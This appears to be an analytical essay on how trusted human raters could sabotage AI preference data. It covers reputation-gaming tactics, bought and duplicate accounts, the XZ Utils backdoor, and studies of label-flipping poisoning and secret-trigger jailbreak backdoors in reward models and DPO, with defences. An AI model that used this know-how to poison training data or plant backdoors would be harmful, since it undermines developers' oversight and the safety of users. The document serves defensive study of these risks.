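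**On-off behaviour**, also called strategic oscillation, means alternating between good and bad conduct so that the score never falls too far. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) studied it in several models of trust between software agents. For four of them, including a family of probabilistic models, they proved that a cheat can always find a cycle of good and bad behaviour that works indefinitely. For a fifth, called AER, no fixed cycle works forever, and regaining a given level of trust takes more good behaviour each time.

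A platform can defend against this by making lost trust harder to regain, but honest raters' mistakes limit how harsh the rule can be. Suppose each wrong answer cancels a fixed number of right ones. If honest raters are right 95% of the time, that number can be as high as 19 before their scores start to fall. If they are right only 70% of the time, the limit is about 2.3. Preference comparisons are closer to the second case, so they leave little room for a harsh rule.

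**Reputation lag** is the delay between bad behaviour and its effect on the score. A cheat can use the delay to do as much damage as possible. *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) helped draw attention to this weakness. The delay may come partly from slow reporting and partly from work that nobody can judge until later. In one theoretical model of the attack, faster communication among the other users always hurt the attacker on average.

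Rating work has both kinds of delay. With weekly deliveries, a rater who does 500 comparisons a week could finish them all before the developer looks at any. The developer may also discover a false preference only after training a reward model and testing it. Holding back each batch until the gold questions have been scored would remove the first delay, but not the second.

**Cheating only on valuable transactions** exploits scores that count every event equally. A seller can deliver a thousand cheap items, then take payment for an expensive one and never send it, which would lower a beta score only from 0.999 to 0.998. For a rater, the low-stakes items might be comparisons of dinner recipes, and the high-stakes one a question about whether a model should help with a weapon. This is a form of selective lying in which the rater chooses when to lie based on the stakes. It can be combined with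 waiting, since a saboteur may have to work on recipes for months before being offered anything sensitive.

One answer is to require a record at the same level of importance, so that raters can't qualify for weapons questions by rating recipes well. Another is to start small and raise the stakes gradually, which economists have studied as a way to screen partners. This works because a bad partner has to behave well for a long time before they can gain much by cheating. Impatient cheats will give up or reveal themselves early, but a patient saboteur will pass, so gradual promotion makes an attack take more time and effort without excluding the people most committed to it.

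### How well the defences have done in tests

In a talk on the same work, Kerr (2008) argued that researchers often test reputation systems against simple agents that cheat at random and seldom ask whether a motivated attacker could beat them. Kerr and Cohen simulated electronic marketplaces with attackers who relied only on sequences of honest and dishonest sales. These attackers could profit under several published systems. They needed no special access, so raters could potentially use the same method, since they also control the order of their honest and dishonest answers.

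*TrustGuard* (Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, 2005) describes a defence for networks in which strangers' computers share files or services. A participant's score depends on recent behaviour, long-term history and sudden changes between the two, and a sharp fall affects it more than an equally sharp rise. The survey chapter *Reputation Management Systems for Peer-to-Peer Networks* lists two more safeguards in the design, one to detect fake transactions and one to filter out dishonest feedback. In Srivatsa and colleagues' simulations, TrustGuard coped better than earlier systems with participants who alternated between good and bad behaviour.

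These tests probably overstate how well the same defences would protect preference data. In a marketplace or file-sharing network, users can usually tell whether they got what they asked for, so most transactions produce feedback. On a rating platform, feedback comes only from gold questions and overlapping answers, and honest raters often disagree with those. The simulated attackers also tended to want something from the system repeatedly, and a score that makes repeated defection difficult is of little use against a rater who wants to defect only once.

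However, a theoretical analysis of dishonest advisers in trust systems compared many ways they could vary their behaviour over time, and found that pretending to be honest first, known as camouflage, was far from the most harmful. This is plausible if harm means the total information users lose, since an adviser who tells the truth for months provides a lot of good information. Similarly, a rater who gives 10,000 honest comparisons and 100 false ones can do a model more good than harm overall. That may not hold if the 100 false comparisons all concern a single behaviour that matters much more than the rest.

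### Sellers who left eBay

Cabral and Hortaçsu collected the feedback histories of eBay sellers for *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010) and found that sellers received more negative feedback than their lifetime average just before leaving the site. The defection rule predicts this, because a seller who has decided to stop selling no longer benefits from a good reputation.

Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave, so some may have left because things had gone wrong. Others may have neglected their last orders while busy with something else. The feedback records don't show which sellers, if any, planned to take buyers' money and leave.

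The study also found that a typical seller's weekly sales were growing by 5% before the first negative rating and shrinking by 8% afterwards. Later negative ratings had much less effect but arrived 25% faster, possibly because sellers make less effort once their record is no longer perfect. A platform that relies on spotless records may create the same problem among raters, since those who have lost the top score have less to protect.

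Buyers on eBay noticed the decline because they had paid for something and didn't get what they expected. The main difference in rating work is that nobody receives a false preference and feels cheated. But a rater who knows that a project is closing has similar incentives to a seller who is about to leave, so a developer can expect some decline in quality then even if no one is hostile. This makes a saboteur who defects in the last week harder to pick out. Some sellers may also have returned under new names, as raters could.

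### The XZ Utils backdoor

The best-documented case of patient sabotage comes from open-source software, where volunteers maintain programs that anyone can use and inspect. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. For years, one unpaid developer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on it.

Someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first patch in October 2021 and kept contributing useful changes. In 2022, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over some control. Observers now suspect that these accounts belonged to the same operation. By early 2023, Jia Tan could add code directly to the project, and later that year began issuing its releases. In February 2024, about 28 months after the first patch, Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor. On affected systems,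 it would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote servers.

Jia Tan hid most of the malicious code in files that looked like test data. The instructions that activated it were only in the packaged release, not in the public source code that other developers would normally read. The attack exploited a gap in the checking that Jia Tan had plenty of time to learn about while doing honest work.

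Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor by accident. While measuring another program's performance, he noticed that SSH logins were using an unusual amount of processing power and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024. The compromised versions had reached some test releases of Linux but not the stable versions that most servers use. No one has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

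Freund discovered the backdoor by investigating a side effect, not because of anything in Jia Tan's standing with the project. The attack might have lasted much longer if the backdoor had been faster. Afterwards, developers reviewed Jia Tan's earlier contributions to this and other projects. They found that a November 2021 change to a different program, libarchive, had replaced a safer way of printing text with a less safe one. It isn't clear whether that was deliberate, but Jia Tan's record had seemed harmless until people had a reason to reread it.

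The case shows that someone will do more than two years of useful work to gain the trust needed for one act of sabotage. An overworked organisation came to depend on a productive newcomer, gave that person more access and checked them less. A rater gains trust in the same way when they become a reviewer or their answers need fewer confirmations.

A rater, however, has much less to gain. A single malicious release could have given the attacker access to a vast number of servers, and the attacker could design and test its effect in advance. A rater's false preferences are mixed with other people's, and the rater can't easily find out what the trained model has learned from them. On the other hand, investigators could take the backdoor's code apart and trace it to an account, whereas a false preference is one click on the wrong answer and looks exactly like an honest mistake.

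## Duplicate, bought and automated accounts

Like the XZ Utils project, a rating platform may not know who is behind an account. A trust score is attached to the account rather than to the person using it. A saboteur could therefore build good records on several accounts at once, buy or borrow an account that already has one, or return under a new name after losing an account for cheating.

### One person, many votes

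In a Sybil attack, one party runs many accounts that pass for different people. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked whether the members of a computer network could prevent this without a central authority to vouch for identities. They could set each account a task that uses up some resource, such as computing power, since one computer shouldn't be able to do the work of ten. Douceur showed that this fails in two ways. A participant with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members. And unless all the accounts take the test at the same time, even a weak participant can pass it for one account after another. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones also fails, because enough false accounts can vouch for more. Douceur concluded that without a trusted authority, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

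A platform's qualification quiz is a test of this kind, with skill and time as the resources. It shows that whoever passed can do the work, but not that two passing accounts belong to different people. A second account could also make the gold questions less effective. Appen normally corrects raters' mistakes on these questions, so someone who repeated the job from another account would already know many of the answers.

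The company that runs a rating platform is a central authority, which Douceur's network lacks. It can ask raters for identity documents, but it then relies on the documents being genuine and on their owner doing the work.

Extra accounts do the most damage to redundancy, which relies on three answers coming from three people. Suppose a platform has 995 honest raters and five saboteurs who share a goal, and it assigns each item to three accounts at random. If each saboteur has one account, they will hold a majority on about one item in 17,000. If each has ten accounts and keeps them all as busy as an honest rater's, that rises to about one in 150. A person could hardly do ten raters' work for long, but software might be able to.

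A saboteur can also gain voting weight by splitting work between accounts, because each additional correct answer on an account adds less weight than the one before. Under the simple Bayesian rule, 900 gold answers with no mistakes give one account a weight of 6.8. Three accounts with 300 each have a weight of 5.7 apiece, or 17.1 together if all three judge the same item.

Traupman (2007), in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, simulated attacks with fake accounts on a market that used EigenTrust, a reputation system in which praise from well-regarded users counts for more. Attackers carried out fake transactions with their own extra accounts. Even one extra account measurably raised an attacker's reputation, and 50 accounts more than doubled it. In another version, attackers passed some of their reputation to the extra accounts, which they could use for cheating and then discard.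 Users whom the operators had picked as trustworthy from the start could give their fake accounts nine times as much reputation as other users could, while losing only about 5% of their own.

If a score depends only on the developer's gold questions, raters can't raise it by endorsing each other's work. A score based on agreement with other raters, as under Toloka's majority vote rule, gives a group of false accounts more opportunity to raise their scores by agreeing with each other. Peer review may be riskier still, because a trusted reviewer who also ran several ordinary accounts could approve the work from those accounts.

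### Starting again as a newcomer

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a community where anyone can take a new name for free. Many people meet at random, choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and occasionally make mistakes. If everyone trusted newcomers fully, a cheat could exploit someone, drop the name and start again with a clean record. Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to put up with poor treatment until they have built a reputation, because a cheat who changes names has to go through it again. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement sustains much more cooperation in this model. Honest newcomers are therefore treated poorly too, because people can change names freely.

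Mechanical Turk started newcomers at a 100% approval rate instead of making them earn it, so a worker who had fallen to 94% would have had a better rating on a new account. Amazon's identity checks could block the new account, and customers could exclude it by requiring a minimum number of approved tasks. The beta reputation score is safer because it starts newcomers at 0.5, so only raters who have scored below that gain by starting over.

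Dues deter people from returning only if they have to give up something they value. Suppose a rater who cheats for pay saves $200 worth of effort before the platform closes the account. The dues must then be worth at least $200 to make returning unprofitable, or about 13 hours of unpaid work at the $15 median hourly wage in the Communications Workers of America survey. If 1,000 people join and five of them are returning cheats, the 995 honest beginners together give up $199,000 to deter those five. Some of Sama's workers took home $1.32 an hour, so $200 was more than 150 hours' pay for them.

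A low starting weight with full pay wouldn't deter this cheat. It works better against saboteurs, who want influence, because they must do more honest work after each defection before their votes count for much. Honest beginners lose influence too, and the developer pays for judgments it largely ignores. If the platform also gives low-weight raters less work, beginners lose income as well.

Friedman and Resnick also considered entry fees, which would let a community trust newcomers immediately but would exclude people who expect to earn little. Traupman similarly notes that, if a system charges for accounts and transactions, it's unclear whether a fee high enough to prevent abuse would be low enough for honest users. A platform could return the fee after a period of good work, but people without savings would still struggle to pay it, while a saboteur with a rich sponsor could easily afford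 it.

### Accounts for sale and rent

Dues make an established account more valuable, because its buyer avoids them. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in accounts on several AI training platforms, including CrowdGen, Prolific and Outlier, which belongs to the data company Scale AI. Sellers and buyers meet in Facebook and WhatsApp groups, one of which had about 1,000 members. Their usual motive is the difference in wages between countries. Someone in Kenya or India can earn more by buying a European or American account, or by doing the work for its owner and splitting the pay.

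AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as a buyer and paid $100 for an Outlier account, but received only a demand for another $50. They also posed as an owner who would pay workers 40% of the earnings, and spoke to six people from Kenya. Two offered evidence that they had worked on accounts belonging to other people, one Canadian and one Italian. Another claimed to manage a team and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Workers evidently want such arrangements, but the failed purchase suggests that many of the accounts on offer may not exist.

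Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI training accounts, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after Business Insider alerted it. Internal documents showed that Scale AI had struggled with duplicate and fraudulent accounts for years and had tried to reduce cheating by barring people in some countries from projects.

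AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. A spokesperson did not answer directly, but said that everyone must pass identity verification before working and that the company investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them when necessary. An American student who works for Outlier told the reporters that the company had begun banning significantly more people.

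None of these reports describes a buyer who wanted to damage a model, but a transfer makes the trust score misleading even when the buyer isn't hostile. Suppose an owner with 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones hands the account to someone who is right only 70% of the time. The beta score will take about 250 more checked answers to fall below 0.9. If one item in ten is a gold question, the new user will complete about 2,500 comparisons before then. A forgetting factor would shorten this delay considerably.

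A saboteur can buy an established account instead of doing months of honest work to build one. The seller doesn't have to know the buyer's purpose or give any false answers. Requiring a longer record would still help by making suitable accounts rarer and more expensive, but a saboteur who could afford one wouldn't have to wait.

### Workers under false identities

Some remote workers hold jobs under someone else's identity. The best-documented cases involve North Koreans in IT. In June 2025, the US Justice Department announced that North Korean workers using stolen and fake identities had obtained jobs at more than 100 American companies. The following month, a court sentenced an Arizona woman, Christina Chapman, to 102 months in prison for helping such workers. The department said her scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, involved 309 US businesses and brought in more than $17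 million.

Most of these workers seem to have wanted the wages, which helped fund the North Korean government. One indictment from the June announcement describes something closer to patient sabotage. Prosecutors allege that two North Koreans got jobs at cryptocurrency companies in 2020 and 2021 and won the trust of their employers, who then gave them projects with access to the companies' funds. In early 2022, one allegedly stole about $175,000 and the other about $740,000.

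The department's announcements of these cases concern IT jobs and don't mention anyone rating model outputs. They show that an organised group can get many people through hiring procedures that are often more demanding than a rating platform's sign-up. They don't show whether such a group would want to influence a model's training. The reward for submitting false preferences would be neither immediate nor certain, unlike the reward for stealing cryptocurrency.

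### Whether software has made patience cheap

A saboteur who rates by hand has time to build good records on only a few accounts. Software that could do acceptable rating work would let them build many at once.

The best-known evidence that software can pass for a careful human comes from surveys. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completes online questionnaires on its own. The agent answers as an invented person, remembers its earlier answers and writes in a style suited to that person's education level. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. Westwood also calculated that adding 10 to 52 artificial responses, at about five cents each, would have changed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

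This is strong evidence that ordinary attention checks no longer distinguish people from software, but weaker evidence about rating work. A survey is a single short session in which most questions have no right answer, so an agent only has to be attentive and consistent. Westwood's agent didn't have to keep up a trust score. A rater has to judge well over weeks or months, and may face gold questions, reviewers and screen monitoring.

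Other studies have tested whether language models can do the judging. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and human experts compare pairs of chatbot answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. A trust score based on agreement would have ranked GPT-4 at least as high as a typical expert. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) found that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than Mechanical Turk workers at labelling tweets and news articles. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the cost of a worker's label.

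Current models are much more capable than those in either study. But developers increasingly pay people for judgments that models can't yet make reliably, such as those of medical or scientific experts. Software is most likely to earn a high score on general comparisons and on gold questions with a clear winner, which are also the easiest gold questions for a developer to write.

Suppose a saboteur wants 100 accounts, each with a record of 1,000 comparisons. At three minutes per comparison, one person would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Software that did it for one cent per comparison would cost $1,000. If the platform paid $15 an hour for those 5,000 hours, the accounts would earn about $75,000. On these assumptions, the saboteur would profit from building trust and could wait for the right moment without losing money.

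The saboteur would still need 100 accounts that passed as different people. Because cheap software can do the rating, the main obstacle is now obtaining identities, where it used to be labour. Accounts running the same model also tend to share more mistakes than human raters do. If two raters are each wrong on 20% of items and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 4%. Two accounts using the same model could share errors on nearly 20%. In practice the difference would be smaller, since honest people also get the same hard items wrong.

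This test would also flag ordinary raters who secretly use the same chatbot, a practice for which OpenAI's contractors can lose their jobs. These raters give a saboteur some cover, because a platform that finds many accounts with matching errors will probably assume the raters were saving effort. No public experiment appears to have had software build up trust on a rating platform and then abuse it, so the danger is still inferred from how well models do the separate parts of the job.

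### What identity checks achieve

A document check at sign-up can show that an account belongs to a real person. Comparing that person's face with those of existing users can reveal duplicate accounts. Repeating the face check before each session makes it harder to sell or rent the account. None of these checks shows whether the account holder, someone else or a program chooses the answers after the session begins.

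The direct cost of identity checks is low. Didit's *Identity Verification for the Gig Economy*, a vendor's sales page, lists a full identity check at $0.33, a face check at the start of a shift at $0.15 and a search for a matching face at $0.05. A rater on $15 an hour earns the price of a shift check in 36 seconds. The vendor claims only that regular shift checks lower the risk of account renting.

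Food delivery companies already use such checks. Fortune (2025) reported that a watchdog group had found "a thriving black market in driver accounts" for Uber, DoorDash and similar services. Biometric Update describes a Facebook page that offered to help people in the UK who were having trouble renting an Uber Eats account because of its selfie check. Delivery companies there responded with more frequent facial checks. The selfie check evidently made renting accounts harder, but sellers soon offered ways around it.

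The larger harm is to workers' privacy. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* argues that Outlier, which it says has more than 900,000 workers, collects huge amounts of personal data and forces people through an "invasive biometric verification" before they can earn money. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the complaints concern repeated face checks by an outside company, Persona, as well as advertising trackers and unanswered requests from workers for their own data. No regulator had ruled on the complaints when the article appeared.

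Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that the company says it discloses its practices and requires workers' consent. Scale AI also said its tools verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and ensure accurate payments.

The trade in accounts gives Scale AI a reason to repeat its checks, because a check at sign-up can't detect a later sale. It's harder to judge whether this justifies checking as often as it does, since the company hasn't published how many transferred accounts the checks catch. Workers' consent is also open to question when refusing means losing income. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Outlier's notice on screen monitoring relies on the company's "legitimate interests" under European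 privacy law, not on consent. The notice covers a tool, separate from these checks, that captures the screen about once a minute on some projects. Workers can refuse it, but then can't do paid sessions on those projects.

Stored identity data creates a further risk. Popular AI reports that Outlier's privacy policy allows it to keep verification data for up to two years after a worker's last contact. Gioino (2026) reported in February that researchers had found nearly 2,500 files of Persona's front-end code publicly accessible online. The files showed that the software compared faces with watchlists. Exposed code is much less serious than leaked passports or face scans, but the discovery gives workers reason to ask how well such companies protect their data. Stolen identity documents could also help someone open more false accounts.

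Proof of personhood is meant to limit people to one account each without revealing who they are. World ID, for example, uses a device that photographs a person's irises and turns the images into a unique code. Friedman and Resnick proposed a related idea in 2001. In their scheme, an authority gives each person one free pseudonym that they can't replace, and encryption prevents the authority from knowing which pseudonym belongs to whom. A platform that accepted only such pseudonyms could trust newcomers sooner, since none of them would be a banned rater under a new name.

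The drawback of proof of personhood is that a wrongful ban could end a person's career in rating if many platforms shared the same proof and exchanged lists of banned raters. Honest raters sometimes lose access because of a bad day or a faulty gold question, and at present some of them can start again elsewhere. A fair system would need an appeals process and an expiry date for bans. It would also have to deal with people who sell or lend their credentials, because proving that someone is unique doesn't stop them from letting another person use the account.

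In the earlier example, perfect identity checks would cut the five saboteurs' accounts from 50 to five, so they would again very rarely form a majority on items with three raters. The checks would not remove the five people, who could all pass using their real identities. The contractor who told 404 Media about choosing the worst response on purpose did not mention using a false identity or a second account.

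## How much a few trusted saboteurs could change a model

If 1,000 raters do equal amounts of work, five saboteurs who lie on every item produce 0.5% of the preference comparisons. Whether that is enough to do harm depends on their goal. Making a model worse at everything takes a large share of the data, but shifting its answers on one subject takes much less because only the comparisons on that subject matter. Planting a hidden trigger, a word or phrase that changes the model's behaviour only when it appears in a prompt, can also take little data, but the attacker usually has to do more than pick answers. Researchers call these attacks preference poisoning.

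### From a false choice to a changed model

Suppose honest raters prefer the better of two kinds of answer 88% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 2 points in the Bradley-Terry model. If saboteurs supply 1% of the comparisons between the two kinds and always choose the worse answer, the lead falls to 1.92. If they supply 10%, it falls to 1.34, and if they supply 43%, it disappears. If honest raters prefer the better answer only 60% of the time, saboteurs can erase the lead by supplying 17% of the comparisons.

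These are shares of the comparisons on one subject, not of the whole dataset. If 500 out of 100,000 comparisons concern one company, 43% of those is about 215, or 0.2% of the dataset. The calculation leaves out what a real reward model carries over from other subjects, so the true number could be higher or lower.

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) explain why lies on one subject add up. They prove that in a simplified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model, reversing a comparison shifts the training signal by the same amount however far training has progressed. If the better answer leads by 2 points, a reversal removes an honest push of 0.12 and adds a false one of 0.88, a total change of 1. If the scores are equal, the pushes are 0.5 each and the total is again 1.

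The direction of the shift depends on how the two answers differ. The combined effect of 100 equally strong reversals is 100 times that of one if they all push the same way, but only about 10 times if their directions are unrelated, so lies with a common theme are much more powerful than scattered ones. Yang and colleagues use this to derive conditions under which no attack of a given size can reach its target. Their experiments on real data were tiny, with 7 false labels among 50 and 10 among 401, and the attacker knew how the model represented each answer. The results support the theory but don't show how many false labels it would take to change a full language model.

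In RLHF, false comparisons can teach the reward model to overrate some kinds of answers. This affects the final model only if the language model writes some answers of those kinds while training against the reward model. DPO has no such stage, so false labels affect the language model directly.

### General damage

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on Anthropic's public preference data, after randomly reversing up to half of the labels. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between better and worse answers in the smaller model, and halving it in the larger model required reversing 33%. If 1,000 raters each gave the same number of labels, about 160 or 330 of them, respectively, would have to reverse every label, so a few saboteurs could not halve the gap this way.

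False labels did more damage when the two responses were close in score. When Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score differences, the reward models learned almost nothing useful, but reversing the 30% with the largest differences left them mostly intact. The more damaging labels are also hard for quality control to catch, because a false label on a close comparison looks like an honest mistake, and gold questions usually have a clear winner.

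The usual measure of a reward model is how often it ranks two answers as raters did. With 10% false labels, this accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu also had the damaged reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. With half of the labels reversed, their picks were no better than random. The scores they gave those picks still kept rising as they had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only the scores would have seen steady progress.

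### A shift on one subject

The earlier experiments used models that are now old and small. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to make LLaMA-7B's answers longer, which would raise costs where customers pay by length. They reversed 5% of the labels in a set of comparisons about safety, which would take the whole output of 50 raters out of 1,000. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, or word fragments, and the model gave longer answers than an unpoisoned one to 73% of test prompts. The reward model's accuracy on safety fell by only one percentage point, but the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%.

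Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, asked how few false labels could have the same effect. Their attacker is an annotator who can set labels but can't change the prompts or answers. Starting from the 5% attack on answer length, they needed 8% to 13% fewer false labels on a dataset of 74,000 comparisons and 20% to 30% fewer on one of 161,000. This would reduce the 50 raters to between 35 and 46. On the larger dataset, the effect also shrank, with the smallest model's answers becoming 27% longer, compared with 55% under the original attack. On a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, the method didn't reduce the number of false labels needed. The calculation requires detailed knowledge of the data and the reward model, which an ordinary rater doesn't have.

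Attackers need to corrupt less data when their goal is narrower. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to promote or demote particular answers. Reversing 0.3% of the labels was enough to make a LLaMA-7B reward model rank the target answers as the attacker wanted every time. They then ran the full RLHF process to promote one randomly chosen answer. The model gave that answer less than 1% of the time without poisoning, 93% of the time with 1% false labels, and 99% of the time with 5% false labels.

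The 0.3% figure is unusually low because the dataset contained many nearly identical answers, so reversing a few comparisons involving answers like the target was enough. The attack was weaker in other settings. In two of three simulated robot tasks, it succeeded only slightly more than half the time, even with 10% false labels.

More recent work suggests that an attack can damage one kind of behavior in a model and leave the rest mostly unchanged. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons. Reversing a small, carefully chosen share of the labels substantially lowered the models' safety scores but barely affected their chat scores. The effect can also spread beyond the false comparisons. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), poisoned reward models strongly preferred the attacker's answers to the ones raters had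 originally liked best, even though that comparison never appeared in training. But that attacker added new text to the dataset, which a rater who only picks between answers can't do.

### Hidden triggers

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, imagined a malicious annotator who both writes prompts and judges answers. The annotator adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better. If the attack works, anyone who knows the word can use it to get harmful answers from the finished model.

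The reward model was easy to corrupt. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, or 212 comparisons, its accuracy at recognising the safer answer fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger word was present. Without the word, accuracy held up even with 10% of the data poisoned, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. Corrupting the final language model took much more poisoned data, about 5% of the total for models of up to 13 billion parameters. A smaller share was enough when training went over the data more times or when the attack covered only one harmful topic.

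Rando and Tramèr's attacker did almost as well with randomly chosen conversations as with the most harmful ones. This makes the attack more realistic for a rater who can't choose tasks. But the attack relies on the rater writing the prompts, and on the developer reusing those prompts in the second stage of training. A developer can make the attack harder by having one person write the prompt and another judge the answers.

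Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, tested the same kind of trigger on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. They report that poisoning 0.5% of the data can be enough under DPO if the attack uses a trigger and the attacker selects the most influential comparisons using a model already trained on the clean data. For Llama 2, this attack reached a harmfulness rating of 3.42 out of 5 after five passes over the data, but had hardly any effect after two. Randomly chosen comparisons had to make up 4% of the data to reach about the same rating.

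Without a trigger, the attack needed far more data. Poisoning 25% of the comparisons, chosen for their influence, did about as much harm as poisoning a random 50%. The most influential comparisons differed between models. Llama 2's barely overlapped with those of the other two, so a saboteur who didn't know which model the developer was training would often pick the wrong ones.

Models also differ greatly in how vulnerable they are. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned 3% of a dataset to make 22 models mention a brand or a political topic when a short question appeared at the end of the prompt. The average increase in mentions ranged from less than 1 to 82 percentage points across the models. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model and 78 for one with 14 billion parameters. Llama 2's larger version,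 however, was less vulnerable than its smaller one. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% of the comparisons under DPO had limited success because the preference the models learned carried over only partly to new prompts.

In most of these experiments, the attacker could edit prompts or answers, but Wang and colleagues created a trigger by changing only the labels. Their trigger was "How" at the start of a question, which was already common in the data. The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one to 70% of questions beginning with "How" and to 54% of other prompts. This effect is much weaker than that of a secret word that unlocks harmful answers, but any rater could contribute to it.

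### From shares of data to numbers of raters

The table below shows how many saboteurs it would take to supply a given share of false labels in a pool of 1,000 raters. In the last two columns, 100 of the raters are trusted, and all the saboteurs are among those 100.

| Share of false labels | Everyone equal | Trusted raters count double | Trusted raters do ten times the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, lying on every item | 5 | 3 | 1 |
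| 0.5%, lying on a tenth of items | 50 | 28 | 10 |
| 5%, lying on every item | 50 | 28 | 10 |
| 5%, lying on a tenth of items | 500 | more than 100 | 95 |
| 16%, lying on every item | 160 | 88 | 31 |

Giving trusted raters more work helps saboteurs more than doubling the weight of trusted raters' judgments does. If saboteurs lie on only a tenth of their items, ten times as many of them are needed, but lying on every item would soon ruin their trust scores. The figures for lying on a tenth of items also apply to a patient saboteur who works honestly for the first nine weeks of a ten-week project and lies throughout the last.

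Many real pools have been much smaller than 1,000. Wu and colleagues note that 70 annotators produced the roughly 330,000 question-and-answer pairs in the safety dataset they used, so four of them could poison nearly 6%. Two of the 40 or so contractors who worked on InstructGPT would have supplied 5% of the data on average. One of the 20 workers who produced most of Anthropic's early data would have supplied 4%, and by lying on a tenth of those items would have corrupted 0.4% of the data. In pools of this size, a few people could reach the shares used in the experiments even if their ratings carried no extra weight.

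Most of the experiments let the attacker choose from the whole dataset, while a rater sees only assigned tasks. Pathmanathan and colleagues' attack at 0.5% used the 212 most influential comparisons out of 42,537. If a platform assigned those comparisons at random to 1,000 raters with equal workloads, five saboteurs would see about one of the 212. The 4% needed with random comparisons is a better guide, and corresponds to 40 of those raters. Saboteurs who want to change a model's behaviour on one subject have an easier task, because they can recognise the subject without knowing anything about the model, but they still have to be assigned enough relevant items.

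None of these experiments gave the attacker's labels extra weight for a good track record. The numbers in the table are based on the assumption that a label with double weight does as much harm as two labels. That is reasonable given the training formula, but it hasn't been tested for this kind of attack.

### Defences inside training

Filters for suspicious data have done poorly. Wu and colleagues tried removing statistical outliers, removing the comparisons that a first model fit worst, and adding randomness to training. On the language model task, none of these had a significant effect on an attack with 0.3% false labels. In a product recommendation test with 10% false labels, adding randomness helped more, cutting the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promoting products and 40% for demoting them. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a standard outlier test couldn't separate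 poisoned comparisons from clean ones even when 5% were poisoned.

These filters examine comparisons without using the raters' identities. Methods such as TriTrust-PBRL do use them to learn a trust value for each rater, but a rater who lies on only a few items would keep a high value.

Another approach limits the effect any false label could have, without trying to find the false ones. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) remove or give less weight to the comparisons whose reversal would move the model most. They tested this on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels reversed. When the attacker had reversed the most influential comparisons, removing them brought the model closer to one trained on clean data, reducing the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attack targeted a particular behaviour, removal reduced the distance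 by only 9.3% compared with a similar method that kept all the data.

This defence suits a large attack better than a few saboteurs. The developer has to set an upper limit on the number of false labels. If the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method discards good data. Yang and colleagues found that with smaller attacks, the defence could do more harm than the attack. The defence may also remove the comparisons the model learns most from.

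*Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence for systems that collect feedback during training. The developer has many people judge the same item and assumes a maximum number of false answers per item. The method then raises the average result in case an attacker has lowered it, with larger increases for lower averages. For example, if 40 out of 100 answers favour an option and up to 10 may be false, the method treats the result as about 45%. The increase encourages the system to keep exploring options that false feedback may have made look bad.

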